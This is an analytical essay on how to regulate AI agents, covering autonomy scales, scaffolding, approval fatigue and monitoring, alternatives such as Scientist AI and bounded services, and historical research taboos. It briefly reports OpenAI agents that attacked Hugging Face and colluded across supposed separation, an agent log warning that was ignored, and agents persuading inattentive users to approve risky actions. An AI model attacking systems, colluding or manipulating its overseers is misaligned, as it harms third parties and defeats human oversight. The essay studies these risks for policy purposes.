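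The coding agent is the hardest case. It writes and runs new code, which is the top level of the scale by Mitchell and colleagues. But they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a programmer who can refuse every command seems to be a constraint. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the agent could belong at level four because the user mainly approves its actions. But they also write that an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

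A ban on the top level alone might forbid the supervised programmer's tool but permit the unsupervised long-running agent. If that agent has only a browser and an email account, and cannot run new code, it is at level four and Mitchell and colleagues would not rule it out. Yet they acknowledge that an agent that can operate a computer like a human user could delete files, impersonate people or spend money from a stored credit card without setting off any warning.

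### Putting a scaffold around a permitted model

Someone can turn the chat assistant in the table into an agent without changing the model. They write a program that gives the model a goal, asks for the next action, carries it out, returns the result and asks again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent from a single prompt by this loop of gathering context, acting and observing the outcome. By 2023, a program called AutoGPT was chaining calls to OpenAI's GPT-4 in this way to pursue goals on a user's computer.

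If regulators judge the model at release, the rule misses anyone who later adds a scaffold that makes it an agent. To prevent this, Aguirre's definition of autonomy includes systems that someone can easily make autonomous, and he requires a "passive" system to stay passive under modest modification. But he lists GPT-4 as a system without strong autonomy, even though AutoGPT had already used it as an agent. That may have been fair, since he thought the general systems of the time weren't competent enough to be trusted with complex actions. As models improve, the same test could put every capable chat assistant in his strictest category, including the tool AI that he wants developers to build instead.

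Deciding which systems to cover seems to be the central difficulty. Rules on models cover tools that could become agents, while rules on finished systems have to apply to everyone who can write a scaffold. Regulating finished systems fits the purpose better because the harm comes from them, but it is harder to enforce on people who run downloaded models themselves.

Boddy and Joseph's probes have this problem too, because they read the model's internals and not the software around it. A scaffold could restart the model every time it gives up, which would make the whole system very persistent even if the probe's persistence reading stayed low. The coding agent's approval step may also be in the surrounding software, where a probe wouldn't find it.

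Testers could check for this failure by putting a permitted model into widely available scaffolds and measuring how many more long tasks it completes. A large improvement would mean that the model's classification as a non-agent is worth little. Companies that run models for customers could also look for long chains of requests with no human input between them.

### Approval as a formality

A rule that requires human approval works only if people read what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company acknowledges that most are probably for safe, routine commands, so the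 high rate doesn't prove carelessness. More worryingly, people in testing caught a disguised dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode, which lets the agent proceed without asking about each step, caught 89%.

Anthropic has made auto mode the default for several subscription plans. It reports that the mode did as well as manual review or better on every measure it tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since business customers who use the mode submit about 25% more code changes. But if its figures are right, a rule requiring approval for every command would make this product less safe. Changing a default setting was also enough to move the product from asking about each step to working mostly alone, which shows how easily a product can cross a line based on human approval.

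People who stop approving each action don't necessarily stop supervising. Experienced users of Claude Code let it work for longer but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. Interrupting may be better supervision than approving every action, but someone has to be watching, which is unlikely overnight during a week-long run.

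Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem for agents at level four, and worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. Regulators could measure how quickly people approve requests, and occasionally plant a harmful request to see whether anyone refuses it. The planted requests would be much more informative than approval speed.

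### New labels and lost tools

Companies have recently wanted to call their products "agents". Mitchell and colleagues found the word applied to everything from systems that answer a single prompt to customer support systems that run over many steps. A restriction would give companies a reason to avoid the word, and they would probably rename some of the same products "assistants" or "workflows". The sign of this would be a new name on a product with the same tools, permissions and length of unsupervised operation.

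Companies could claim an exemption without lying, because the technical terms are unsettled. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. One scale it reproduces reserves full autonomy for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight. Under the five-level scale based on program control, any agent that writes and runs new code is fully autonomous. A developer could cite the first scale to show that its product is exempt, while a campaigner could cite the second to show that the same product is forbidden.

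A restriction can also cover too many systems. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Read literally, the ban on agents that write and run code would therefore take away a tool that many programmers use. The bar proposed by Chan and colleagues could also cover too much. They mention that Google uses reinforcement learning to control cooling in data centers. A similar controller in a power station would act directly, pursue a numerical goal and plan ahead, in one of the sectors they name.

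Frequent requests to exempt systems with good safety records would suggest that a line is in the wrong place. Regulators often avoid this problem by writing rules for a specific activity. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of self-driving vehicles, for which regulators tend to require testing and certification before use. This approach is difficult to copy for agents that can do many different jobs. The paper also distinguishes between choosing a goal, which it reserves for the user, and choosing how to reach it, which the user delegates to the agent. A rule that only forbade systems from setting their own goals would miss the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because people had given them their task.

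### Whether anyone can measure agency

A reliable measure of agency would give different testers the same answer, detect changes to a system's scaffold, and help predict which systems cause problems. There is little evidence that any current measure does this.

Boddy and Joseph offer no measurements and say that their approach still needs testing. They build on an experiment that used probes to identify and change what a language model had inferred about its user's age, gender, education and social status. That result is encouraging for the technique, but a guess about someone's age is much simpler to find than a tendency to keep pursuing a goal for days. They are right that existing tests mix up agency with intelligence, because the tests mostly record how many tasks an agent completes.

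Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to separate the two. A tester first leaves the agent alone with a set of tasks, and if it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level five. If it doesn't, a person on standby helps, first with approvals and then with advice, until it succeeds. The amount of help determines the level. But Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how much the developer designs the agent to work without its user, whereas this procedure measures how much help the agent needs. An incompetent agent that acts without asking would fail the first round and be rated less autonomous than a competent one. The result also depends on the success rate the tester picks. Feng and colleagues present the procedure as an early idea and report no trial of it.

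Smaller questions are easier to test. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026) deals with agents in fields like financial compliance and health advice, where an agent should sometimes refuse to answer and refer the case to a specialist. If people have labeled which cases the agent should refer, a computer can check whether it did. This could work well for a known list of situations, but an agent on the open internet will meet many that nobody has labeled.

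Records of real use also help in deciding which systems to restrict. Anthropic's study of how people use its agents, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), concludes that neither capability tests nor usage data give a complete picture alone. Together they suggest that users allow models less freedom than the models can handle. Usage data can therefore understate how autonomously an agent would act if its users gave it more freedom.

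A restriction could refer to facts about the finished system that an engineer knows and an inspector can check: how long it runs without a human decision, which accounts and networks it can reach, whether it can run new code, and who can stop it. For now, these are probably a better basis than a single score for agency. A rule might require permission for any general-purpose agent that works for more than a day with open internet access and no human decisions. The one-day limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and developers would build agents that stop after 23 hours and start again, so the rule would have to treat a restarted agent as continuing the same run. But two engineers looking at the same system would usually agree on whether the rule covered it.

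## Choosing what to build instead of agents

A laboratory barred from running an AI agent for a week at a time will still want the heat-resistant enzyme it was looking for. It will accept the restriction more willingly if the permitted systems are good. Better permitted systems also reduce what a developer gains by building agents, much as a fine would.

### Many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to the single mind with goals that writers on superintelligence have usually pictured. Comprehensive AI Services is a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Its general ability comes from a service that develops new services. When no existing service meets a customer's need, the development service builds one that does, under human guidance. The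 collection could eventually match a superintelligence, although no part of it has a broad goal.

The enzyme laboratory might use one service to propose variants, another to predict their structures and a third to draft the protocol, with a scientist passing work between them.

Drexler thinks specialized AI tools can speed up AI research in the same way, without a system that rewrites itself. People could guide and monitor the work from outside the fastest part of the loop. A service can also have broad knowledge, as when a translator knows a great deal about the world but only translates. This makes the idea compatible with today's industry, in which companies sell a few general models for thousands of tasks. Without an added scaffold, a general model that translates a contract and then stops is arguably providing a bounded service.

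Drexler claims that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value" beyond what AI services provide. He concedes that services could help bad actors, produce addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers need to study how to stop agent-like behavior from emerging in a collection of services. He worries less about collusion, which he considers fragile and easy to disrupt, at least among question-answering systems. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated even though they were supposed to be separate, which is a bad sign for anyone who plans to rely on separation alone, although they were not question-answering systems.

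### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

With Scientist AI, Bengio proposes keeping general capability in one system while trying to remove its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* claims that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and ways to act on the world, all at once. Scientist AI would have the intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to report probabilities.

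It combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the available data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Each theory gets a weight proportional to how well it predicts the data, multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the theory's length. If the factor halves with each extra bit, a theory that is 10 bits longer than another but fits equally well gets 1/1,024 of the other's weight.

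Suppose two theories of heat resistance have weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first gives a variant a 90% chance of surviving and the second gives it 20%. The inference machine's estimate is the weighted average, 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%, whereas a system that used only the more likely theory would estimate 90%. Averaging also makes the system more cautious, because a plausible theory that predicts harm affects the estimate even when another theory is more likely. Nobody can average over every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the result.

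Bengio now leads research at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for the approach's safety, which depends on two rules about training.

The training data separates claims from facts. If a web page states that a drug works, the data records only that someone wrote this. Whether the drug works is a hidden variable whose probability the predictor has to estimate. The predictor therefore learns to explain what people write, including their lies and ambitions, and is less likely to imitate it.

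The other rule, consequence invariance, forbids developers from rewarding a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. They can't even choose between saved versions by checking which one made better forecasts after release, because that would favor a version that made the world easier to predict.

A guardrail then compares the probability of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it gives no answer. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). If an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.69, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer.

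Under the main theorem, the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Among randomly initialized predictors with the same training error, some share is dangerous. *R* is the largest this share gets at any level of error, and *C* is the most that training can multiply it. If *R* is one in a million and *C* is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

The proof is short, so the argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues use a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot to illustrate why they might be. The predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages for the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of making all of them would be 10^−20,000.

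They call this number illustrative and rightly don't assume that the errors are independent. A predictor that fails to recognize slow emotional manipulation might make all 10,000 errors for that reason. In the extreme case where the errors always occur together, the chance is 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R*. Testers could disprove a claim that dangerous predictors are rare by finding many of them, but a failed search wouldn't prove the claim.

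The theorem also leaves out misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and groups of interacting predictors.

### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had published a design and an argument. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development. The July paper gives requirements for separating claims from facts but no finished algorithm, and leaves experiments for later. In 2025 Bengio and his co-authors noted that researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only on short theories in specialized fields, using networks much smaller than the leading models.

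Their short-term plan is to adapt an existing leading model into a guardrail that estimates the harm from an agent's proposed actions. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying that LawZero wants to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. Canada and Germany have since promised money, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*. Bengio thinks the guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, so it would need full-scale training. A successful guardrail would also make agents easier to sell, which conflicts with the project's aim of having fewer of them.

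### Tools with guarantees

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes a range of tools instead of one architecture. He would keep narrow systems, passive systems that answer questions, and general systems that do not exceed human ability. Developers could combine these with ordinary software into larger systems that people can monitor. No AI component would come close to human-level general intelligence, although the whole system might be general and very capable.

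People would make the important decisions. Where a tool acts alone, its developer would have to guarantee limits on what it can do, give a numerical estimate of the chance of failure, and justify that estimate. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. Aguirre hopes that developers will eventually prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always shut a system down. Such proofs currently work for short programs and simple properties, and he calls the larger plan very ambitious.

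"A combination of models and ordinary code" could also describe an agent. Aguirre's version remains a tool because a person makes the important decisions, but a customer who wants faster results can remove that person.

He thinks society "may lose surprisingly little" by stopping at tools. We already have biologists and chemists, and powerful tools would make them much more productive. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this a real downside. But he argues that if more powerful systems have some enormous benefit, almost everyone can still enjoy it later, once someone can build them safely, whereas a catastrophe might be permanent.

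"Almost everyone" leaves out people who die in the meantime. About 60 million people die each year, though even very fast medical progress would save only some of them. How many more people would die without agents depends on how much faster agents would advance medicine than scientists with good tools would.

### Gwern's case against tools

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thinks agents would be much better. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay from 2016 with later additions, argues that tools will lose on both economic value and intelligence:

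1. People want results, not advice. A driver wants to arrive, and directions are only a substitute.
2. A person who has to approve each step slows the process, and this matters more as the AI gets faster.
3. Eventually the person makes things worse. In chess matches between teams of humans and computers, victories from around 2007 increasingly came from human mistakes, even slips of the mouse.
4. Choosing actions makes a system more intelligent, because it can pick which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run.
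5. An agent can always decline to act, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

If all this is right, restraint is unstable, because anyone who switches from tools to agents gains in both ways. According to the essay, regulation and fear of disasters may slow the switch, but the pressure to switch will always be there.

The second premise applies Amdahl's law, which limits how much a whole process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a person takes up a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can never make the process more than 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can at most double its speed this way.

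How much speed is gained by removing the human depends on the work. If a heat test on enzymes takes nine days and a scientist needs one more day to choose the next variants, removing the scientist shortens the cycle from ten days to nine, which makes it about 11% faster. But if a coding agent works for 10 minutes and then waits 50 minutes for a programmer, removing the programmer makes the work six times as fast.

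Results in science follow a similar pattern. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains that a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics or program search with very little time or computation. Methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several "AI scientists", which generate hypotheses and propose experiments, but evidence that these systems can run the full cycle of testing and revising hypotheses is "still often anecdotal".

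Meanwhile, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, AlphaFold, is a narrow tool that has been hugely successful. It doesn't choose experiments, yet two of its developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. DeepMind has released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. But AlphaFold's task is unusually well defined, and it could learn from structures that scientists had spent decades collecting.

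Programming seems to support Gwern's argument much better, given how quickly coding agents have spread. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code also support the third premise, since people missed most of the dangerous commands that the automatic check caught. But business customers who let Claude Code proceed without asking for approval submit only about 25% more code changes, not six times as many. They may have been approving requests almost instantly before, or busier customers may have been more likely to choose that mode. More code changes also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

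The fourth premise is too broad. The essay counts a neural network as acting when it concentrates on one part of its input, which a protein predictor can do without becoming an agent. Choosing experiments is a better example, since experiments that adapt to early results can be much more efficient than fixed ones. But a predictor can supply what that choice requires. The two theories of heat resistance give one variant 90% and 20%, so testing it would help show which theory is right. Testing a variant to which both give 50% would not help. Ordinary code can rank the tests by expected information, and the scientist can choose one.

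The fifth premise is nearly true by definition, though the essay adds the condition that the agent must have enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The premise describes the best possible performance and doesn't address risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, could also have declined to act.

### Replies to Gwern

Drexler replies that competition gives companies little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. This fits Amdahl's law, because a company that sets its research priorities once a quarter loses almost no time by having people do it. But the argument is much weaker for the thousands of small decisions in a week of programming, where the competitive pressure to delegate to AI is greatest.

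Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that Gwern has the coordination problem backwards. In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, he gives five reasons to work on "oracles", his term for systems that only answer questions:

- People can ask a weak oracle how to build a better one, or how to build a safe agent.
- Society will have to refuse some more powerful and less safe design eventually, and could do so once it has oracles.
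- A rogue employee could probably make a cautious agent stop asking permission quite easily, and would find an oracle harder to convert.
- Inspectors could check a simple rule that very capable systems may only "output pixels onto a screen".
- Superintelligent oracles may change everyone's thinking so much that planning further ahead is pointless. He says he hates this argument but sees some truth in it.

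Byrnes wrote the post with low confidence and assumed someone had already solved the technical problem of making oracles honest. In 2022 he added a note saying that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking.

His second reason still seems right. Every restriction rules out some tempting design, so temptation isn't a special objection to stopping at oracles. The third reason is much weaker now, because since AutoGPT the barrier has looked low for any oracle that can write good plans.

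The pixel rule is clear, but a second program could get around it by reading the screen and clicking the buttons. One commenter objected that a person could also remain technically involved without making much difference. Another pointed out that a government or company with a profitable system would insist that the next upgrade was still narrow AI.

### When people act on the answers

Predictions can change what they predict. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of navigation apps, which only suggest routes but can make traffic worse when thousands of drivers follow them.

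A predictor's question can even have more than one correct answer. Suppose the enzyme laboratory funds a project only if the predictor gives it more than a 50% chance of success, and that funded projects succeed 70% of the time and unfunded ones 5%. Answers of 70% and 5% are then both correct, because the first gets the project funded and the second gets it dropped. Whatever determines which answer the predictor gives therefore also determines whether the project is funded.

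Bengio and colleagues would leave this choice to the surrounding code, using explicit criteria that people can audit. The 2025 proposal also suggests asking what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world. That doesn't help here, because if the laboratory doesn't fund projects by default, the answer is 5%, and a scientist who took it at face value would drop a promising project.

It is better to ask how likely the project is to succeed if the laboratory funds it, because that question has only one correct answer, 70%. Drexler similarly wants advisory systems to present options with their projected costs, benefits and risks. He argues that advice can be excellent without being designed to win acceptance, but warns that competition may favor systems with perversely appealing messages.

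Careful questions don't stop a user from using a scaffold to turn a predictive AI into an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes how a user could do this with Scientist AI, by repeatedly asking it what an agent with a certain goal would do next and carrying out the answer. The combined system would pursue the goal even if every answer were an honest prediction.

The guarantees in the 2026 paper don't cover this use. LawZero plans some scaffolding of its own, described in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Separate code that people can audit would handle actions such as searching and using tools, and a guardrail would withhold risky answers. This is safer than hiding the agency inside the model. But anyone who obtains a copy of the model can write different code and leave out the guardrail. Aguirre would restrict the public release of powerful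 models because users can usually strip out safety measures.

### Agents with readable plans

If scaffolds are this easy to add, perhaps developers should build agents that people can supervise. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that agents made from language models are safer than the alternatives. A scaffold stores such an agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Developers can state a goal in English instead of translating it into a numerical reward, which the agent might satisfy in an unintended way. They can also read and correct the agent's plans.

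The comparison is mainly with agents whose goals come from reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that language agents are safer than a predictor. It has also become less reassuring as developers have used more reinforcement learning on the language models themselves, because the goal an agent is given in English may then be only one influence on what it does.

Readable text proved useful in 2026, when investigators used logs to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The log of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also contained a clear warning, but nobody acted on it in time. That same year, OpenAI reported that its models' readable reasoning had become harder to monitor. If this continues, the main safety advantage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini described will shrink as the agents become more capable.

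Scientist AI also relies partly on readable reasoning. Its explanations consist of statements in plain language, and the probability of each statement affects the final answer. Training penalizes explanations that don't support their conclusions, so the explanations should be more trustworthy than an agent's notes. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could encode beliefs that never appear in words.

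### A checklist for alternatives

Anyone considering an alternative to agents can ask three things about it:

- **How much value does it keep?** Give one group of users the alternative and another group an agent, and compare how much useful work they finish in a month. Accuracy on single questions misses the time people spend carrying out the answers.
- **How much value does it give up?** List the jobs that people can't do with it, such as watching a patient's results overnight, and estimate what each is worth. Count delays separately, since some benefits would arrive later and others never.
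- **How easily can someone convert it into an agent?** Test it in public scaffolds, like any other permitted model, and repeat the test with the guardrails removed if outsiders will be able to download it.

The table gives rough answers, which only experiments could confirm. The alternatives that keep the most value tend to be the easiest to convert.

| Alternative | Value kept | Value given up | Conversion into an agent |
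|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | High, for one task | All other tasks | Hard, because it can't plan |
| Bounded services | Broad, if people can combine them easily | Long jobs that can't wait for people | Moderate, because someone has to connect the services |
| Scientist AI | Potentially broad, but untested | Fast action without a person | Easy for anyone who has the model |
| General tools with human decisions | Broad | Speed, where people are the bottleneck | Easy, by removing the approval step |

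## Which past research taboos held, and why

Because the most useful alternatives to agents are so easy to convert into agents, a restriction has to rely partly on people who could build agents choosing not to. Scientists and governments have shown this kind of restraint before, and some of their norms have lasted for decades. But the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons program.

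### How a norm forms

In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of an international norm into three stages. First, advocates persuade a few governments that something everyone does is wrong. For example, after seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, the Swiss banker Henry Dunant helped found the Red Cross and campaigned for armies to spare medics and the wounded. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point, and in the second stage the rest follow quickly, largely because they want to belong and to be thought well of. In the last stage, internalization, people stop debating the norm. Much of this happens through professional training, which teaches doctors or soldiers what their colleagues would never do.

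Women's suffrage followed this pattern. The first twenty countries took from 1848 to 1930 to give women the vote, and about 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

According to Finnemore and Sikkink, norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of all states have adopted them. Which states adopt them also matters. The land mine ban gained little from the support of countries that had never made mines, but Britain and France were both producers, and their support in 1997 may have helped prompt many others to join. The ban spread even though the United States refused to sign.

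The one-third figure comes from a handful of successes, and Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody can explain why norms tip or predict when they will. Many norms never tip, including the one promoted by the temperance movement, which shared many organizers with the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms seem to do better when they are clear, when they resemble a norm people already accept, and when they protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. The political scientist Richard Price doubts that the last of these explains much, since chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that armies freely use.

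They also suggest that a norm can be detected, even when people break it, by looking for the excuses they make. When the United States explained at length why it still needed landmines in South Korea, it was acknowledging a norm that it was breaking.

### Six cases

The first two cases concern weapons, and the other four concern biology. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. Reproductive cloning would produce a baby with nearly the same genes as an existing person. Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. Mirror life, which does not exist yet, would consist of organisms such as bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells.

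| Case | What the norm forbids | Clarity of the line | Visibility of a breach | What people give up | Who punishes a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use | First use in war | Very clear | Nobody could hide it | A weapon that some generals wanted to use | Other governments and the public | No use in war since 1945 |
| Biological weapons | Development, production and stockpiling | Blurred, because defensive research looks similar | Low | Little, by the American assessment | Nobody reliably | Soviet Union cheated for about two decades |
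| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments, for a time | Clear | Moderate, through colleagues and publications | Some months of work | Colleagues, then funders | Research resumed under safety rules |
| Reproductive cloning | Creating a cloned baby | Very clear | Low until someone claims a birth | Little | Courts, in many countries | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Clear | Low until someone announces it | A way to prevent some inherited diseases | Colleagues, employers and courts | He Jiankui broke it in 2018 and went to prison |
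| Mirror life | Creating a mirror bacterium | Clear for the finished cell, less so for the steps towards it | Uncertain | A research goal, but no product | Colleagues and funders, so far | Too early to tell |

### Nuclear weapons

There was no nuclear taboo in 1945. About 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings of Japan. In the 1950s, many American leaders expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, predicted in 1956 that the world would accept their use as soon as people could get them.

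*Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) attributes the taboo on using nuclear weapons partly to public pressure. In 1950 a petition to ban the bomb gathered 500 million signatures around the world. A communist-led organization had started it, and the Soviet Union had an interest in stigmatizing weapons that gave the United States an advantage. American officials dismissed Soviet proposals for a ban as propaganda, but both governments felt obliged to hold disarmament talks, which kept the issue under discussion.

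Individual leaders mattered too. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman ordered a halt to atomic attacks. He later gave a civilian agency custody of the weapons, and he was unwilling to use them in Korea. Each year without nuclear use made the next use harder to justify, until restraint became a convention.

The advocates also won the argument over whether nuclear weapons belong in a separate category from conventional ones. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic bombs along with lethal chemical and biological weapons. American officials had feared this comparison and played down reports of radiation sickness because it sounded too much like the effects of poison gas. The Eisenhower administration then promoted a competing norm, under which some uses of nuclear weapons would be acceptable. If it had succeeded, every new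 low-yield weapon would have led to another argument about which uses were acceptable. Under the norm that prevailed, even a small nuclear shell is considered different in kind from a large conventional bomb.

The norm against using nuclear weapons first does not forbid possessing them. The five countries that the 1968 Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers may keep their weapons for now and prepare to use them. They have given up much less than they would by disarming, which probably made the norm easier for them to accept.

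Fear of retaliation could also explain why leaders held back from using nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) argues that this explanation is wrong or incomplete. A tentative taboo emerged in the 1950s, before the two superpowers had reached a stalemate, and American leaders also held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Richard Nixon later said that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have caused an uproar at home and abroad.

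In *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, Schwartz (2024) accepts that there is a norm against using nuclear weapons but thinks it is too weak to be called a taboo. In his survey experiments in the United States and India, between 37% and 54% of respondents supported a nuclear strike in a hypothetical scenario, even when another country carried it out. That much support is hard to reconcile with a taboo, which would make a strike unthinkable. However, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, the scenarios emphasized the military benefits, and respondents didn't have to face the consequences of their answers. Schwartz seems right about public opinion, but the historical evidence about leaders is more relevant to whether anyone will use nuclear weapons.

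Russian nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine do not seem to have changed public opinion on using nuclear weapons much. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes an experiment in which Russian views on using them against NATO countries were stable. Researchers at UMass Amherst say the first results of their American survey challenge claims that the nuclear taboo is eroding.

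### The Soviet biological weapons program

In November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons, after a six-month review concluded that they offered no compelling military advantage. At about the same time, Soviet leaders decided to build a huge new biological weapons program that would use genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) draws heavily on interviews with scientists who worked in the program, because the official documents are still secret.

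Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist and Politburo adviser who did most to win approval, may not have cared much about weapons. He feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind the West. He reportedly said that the Communist Party's Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but several former scientists told him and his co-researcher Milton Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov mainly wanted political power and money for the researchers he favored. Scientists who would prefer to build predictors may face a similar temptation if most of the money is for agents.

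In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. The British draft had also banned weapons research and provided for on-site inspections. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

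Soviet officials then disguised the program as civilian research. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that, in addition to five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on weapons under cover of bodies such as the health ministry and a supposedly civilian drug company. Western governments learned the full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but officials under Vladimir Putin have since denied it.

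The Soviet government also doubted that the Americans had stopped. In August 1972 its health minister toured a former American weapons laboratory that was about to become a cancer research center, and complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had added to these doubts with a deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied it had a secret program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarizes research by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

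As in the stag hunt, mistrust was a reason not to hold back. The United States really had stopped but failed to convince the Soviets. Better evidence might not have changed the outcome, though, because Soviet generals and scientists had their own reasons to want the program.

Soviet officials lied about their biological weapons program for years, which suggests that the norm against these weapons existed in Moscow, if the test is whether violators look for excuses. The officials also had military reasons for secrecy, so the test isn't conclusive. In any case, the norm affected what they admitted far more than what their laboratories made.

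### Four norms in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments, such as putting genes from tumor viruses into bacteria. Researchers appear to have complied. The following February, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them as experience suggested that the experiments were safer than people had feared. It could withdraw grants from researchers who broke the rules. American governments later also used funding to limit stem-cell research and some virus research.

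Asilomar shows that scientists can stop promising work while they assess a danger. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would have accepted a permanent ban, because only seven months passed between the letter and the conference, and the people who paused expected to start again and helped write the rules.

Human reproductive cloning has been off limits for longer. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, many governments banned the cloning of people. In 2002 a company founded by a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never provided evidence. Cloning would be dangerous for the child, and infertile couples usually have better options, so there is little money in it. Companies do clone pets and horses for paying customers, which suggests that the lack of a market for human cloning has helped the taboo hold, though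 people also object more to cloning a child than a horse.

Heritable editing has more potential customers. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit called it irresponsible to proceed before resolving the safety questions and reaching broad agreement in society. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him, his university dismissed him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

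The norm was clear and the punishment was severe, but the punishment came only after the births. Several American scientists had known about the plan and did not make it public. If one of them had reported it to the authorities in time, the norm might have prevented the experiment. The punishment also didn't end interest in the field. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

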